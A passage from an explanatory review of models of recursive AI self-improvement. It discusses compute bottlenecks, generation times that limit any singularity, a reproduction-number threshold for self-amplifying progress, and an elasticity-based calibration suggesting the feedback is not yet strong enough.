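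The hardware problem may be more serious. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some past discoveries may have become possible only as hardware scaled up. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and that AI researchers could run small experiments and extrapolate. But if the best ideas have a better exponent and a worse coefficient, they will perform poorly in small experiments and researchers will reject them. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could make scale-dependent improvements harder to discover as well as harder to benefit from.

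### The time each round takes

In practice, feedback comes in separate rounds, because each new system must go through design, training and testing before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether true divergence is possible.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many generations fit into any period, so capability stays finite no matter how strong the feedback is. Capability can become infinite by some date only if it grows without limit over successive generations and the generation times shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. For example, generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2, so infinitely many generations fit into two units of time, and capability becomes infinite even if each generation adds only the same small gain. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and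 so on also shrink towards zero, but they have no finite sum, so capability stays finite at every date even if each generation multiplies it enormously.

Shrinking doubling times don't produce a singularity if each model generation takes a fixed amount of time. In the table's row for r = 1.4, the doubling after the first 20 would take 14 hours. This doesn't require a new model every 14 hours, because one generation could deliver many doublings at once. But if each generation takes a month, only five fit into the 5.6 months before the supposed singularity, and A is still finite at the end.

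The length of a feedback loop depends on what is being improved. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology takes decades. Ord suggests that growth could start as a slow exponential, speed up while each round of improvement takes less time than the last, continue as a faster exponential once that time stops falling, and finally level off.

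Eth and Davidson anticipated part of this argument. If training became 30 times more efficient, they suggest, a developer could make the next run three times shorter and still use ten times the effective compute. Repeating this would push the generation time towards zero, though they acknowledge that physical limits would eventually end the acceleration. The practical disagreement is therefore about how short a generation could become and how much capability would grow before the acceleration ends.

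Progress can be extremely fast even without a singularity. In the earlier example with q = 2 and separate steps, capability reached 1,806 after four steps, and it passes 10^26 after seven. At six months per generation, those seven steps take three and a half years. Ord similarly concedes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into each year.

His result also limits what anyone can infer from a measured q. If the growth rule is A·log A, for example, the local exponent is above 1 when A is large, and capability grows faster than any exponential but never diverges. A q above 1 over some range is therefore evidence for an explosion but not proof, because divergence depends on the growth rule at all higher levels of capability.

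### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small improvement grows or fades as it passes through successive development cycles. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise later productivity by 10 percent, but only 60 percent of that benefit survives testing and integration, and further progress becomes 5 percent harder. Then R_AI is 0.6 × 10/5 = 1.2, and the improvement amplifies itself.

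Speeding up research in general, for instance by hiring more people, doesn't change R_AI in this model. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. The length of the development cycle limits how fast amplification can be. With a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement takes at least 23 months to double if R_AI = 1.2 and at least six months if R_AI = 2, however much research a laboratory does.

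Self-amplification can also end. Burtsev assumes that σ rises as a research approach nears its limits, so R_AI eventually drops below 1 unless someone finds a new approach. Several laboratories can sustain self-amplification together even if none could alone. For example, if two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, their combined reproduction number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

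The main weakness is the lack of data. Burtsev calls his scenarios illustrations, not forecasts, and does not estimate a, χ or σ for any real laboratory. The threshold also applies only to small changes around the current path, so R_AI above 1 today doesn't imply indefinite growth.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related threshold and attempt to calibrate it. They work with elasticities: the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent, which is the local exponent that relates the two. More efficient algorithms affect the pace of further algorithmic progress in two ways. They may make new improvements easier or harder to find directly, and they make AI more capable, which helps with research. Growth accelerates on its own if

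direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the other two elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8. Adding the direct effect to the product of the other two gives 0.8, so growth slows unless inputs from outside keep rising. If better coding agents raise the last elasticity from 0.8 to 1.3, the sum becomes 1.05 and growth accelerates. The elasticities can fall again if human labour, experiments, data or training compute become bottlenecks, so full automation of AI research does not guarantee acceleration.

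In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch's index. They calculate that the feedback can sustain an acceleration only if each additional point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to a 2.4-fold increase and 15 percent to a fourfold one. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it has been getting stronger.

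They describe this as a rough calculation with vast uncertainty in both the data and the model. The reported speed-ups may be exaggerated, and faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount if experiments are the bottleneck. The 15 percent threshold also depends on how the other elasticities behave when outside inputs stop growing, and the historical data come from a period when compute was rising quickly.

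AI companies could narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord also asks for the generation time, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.
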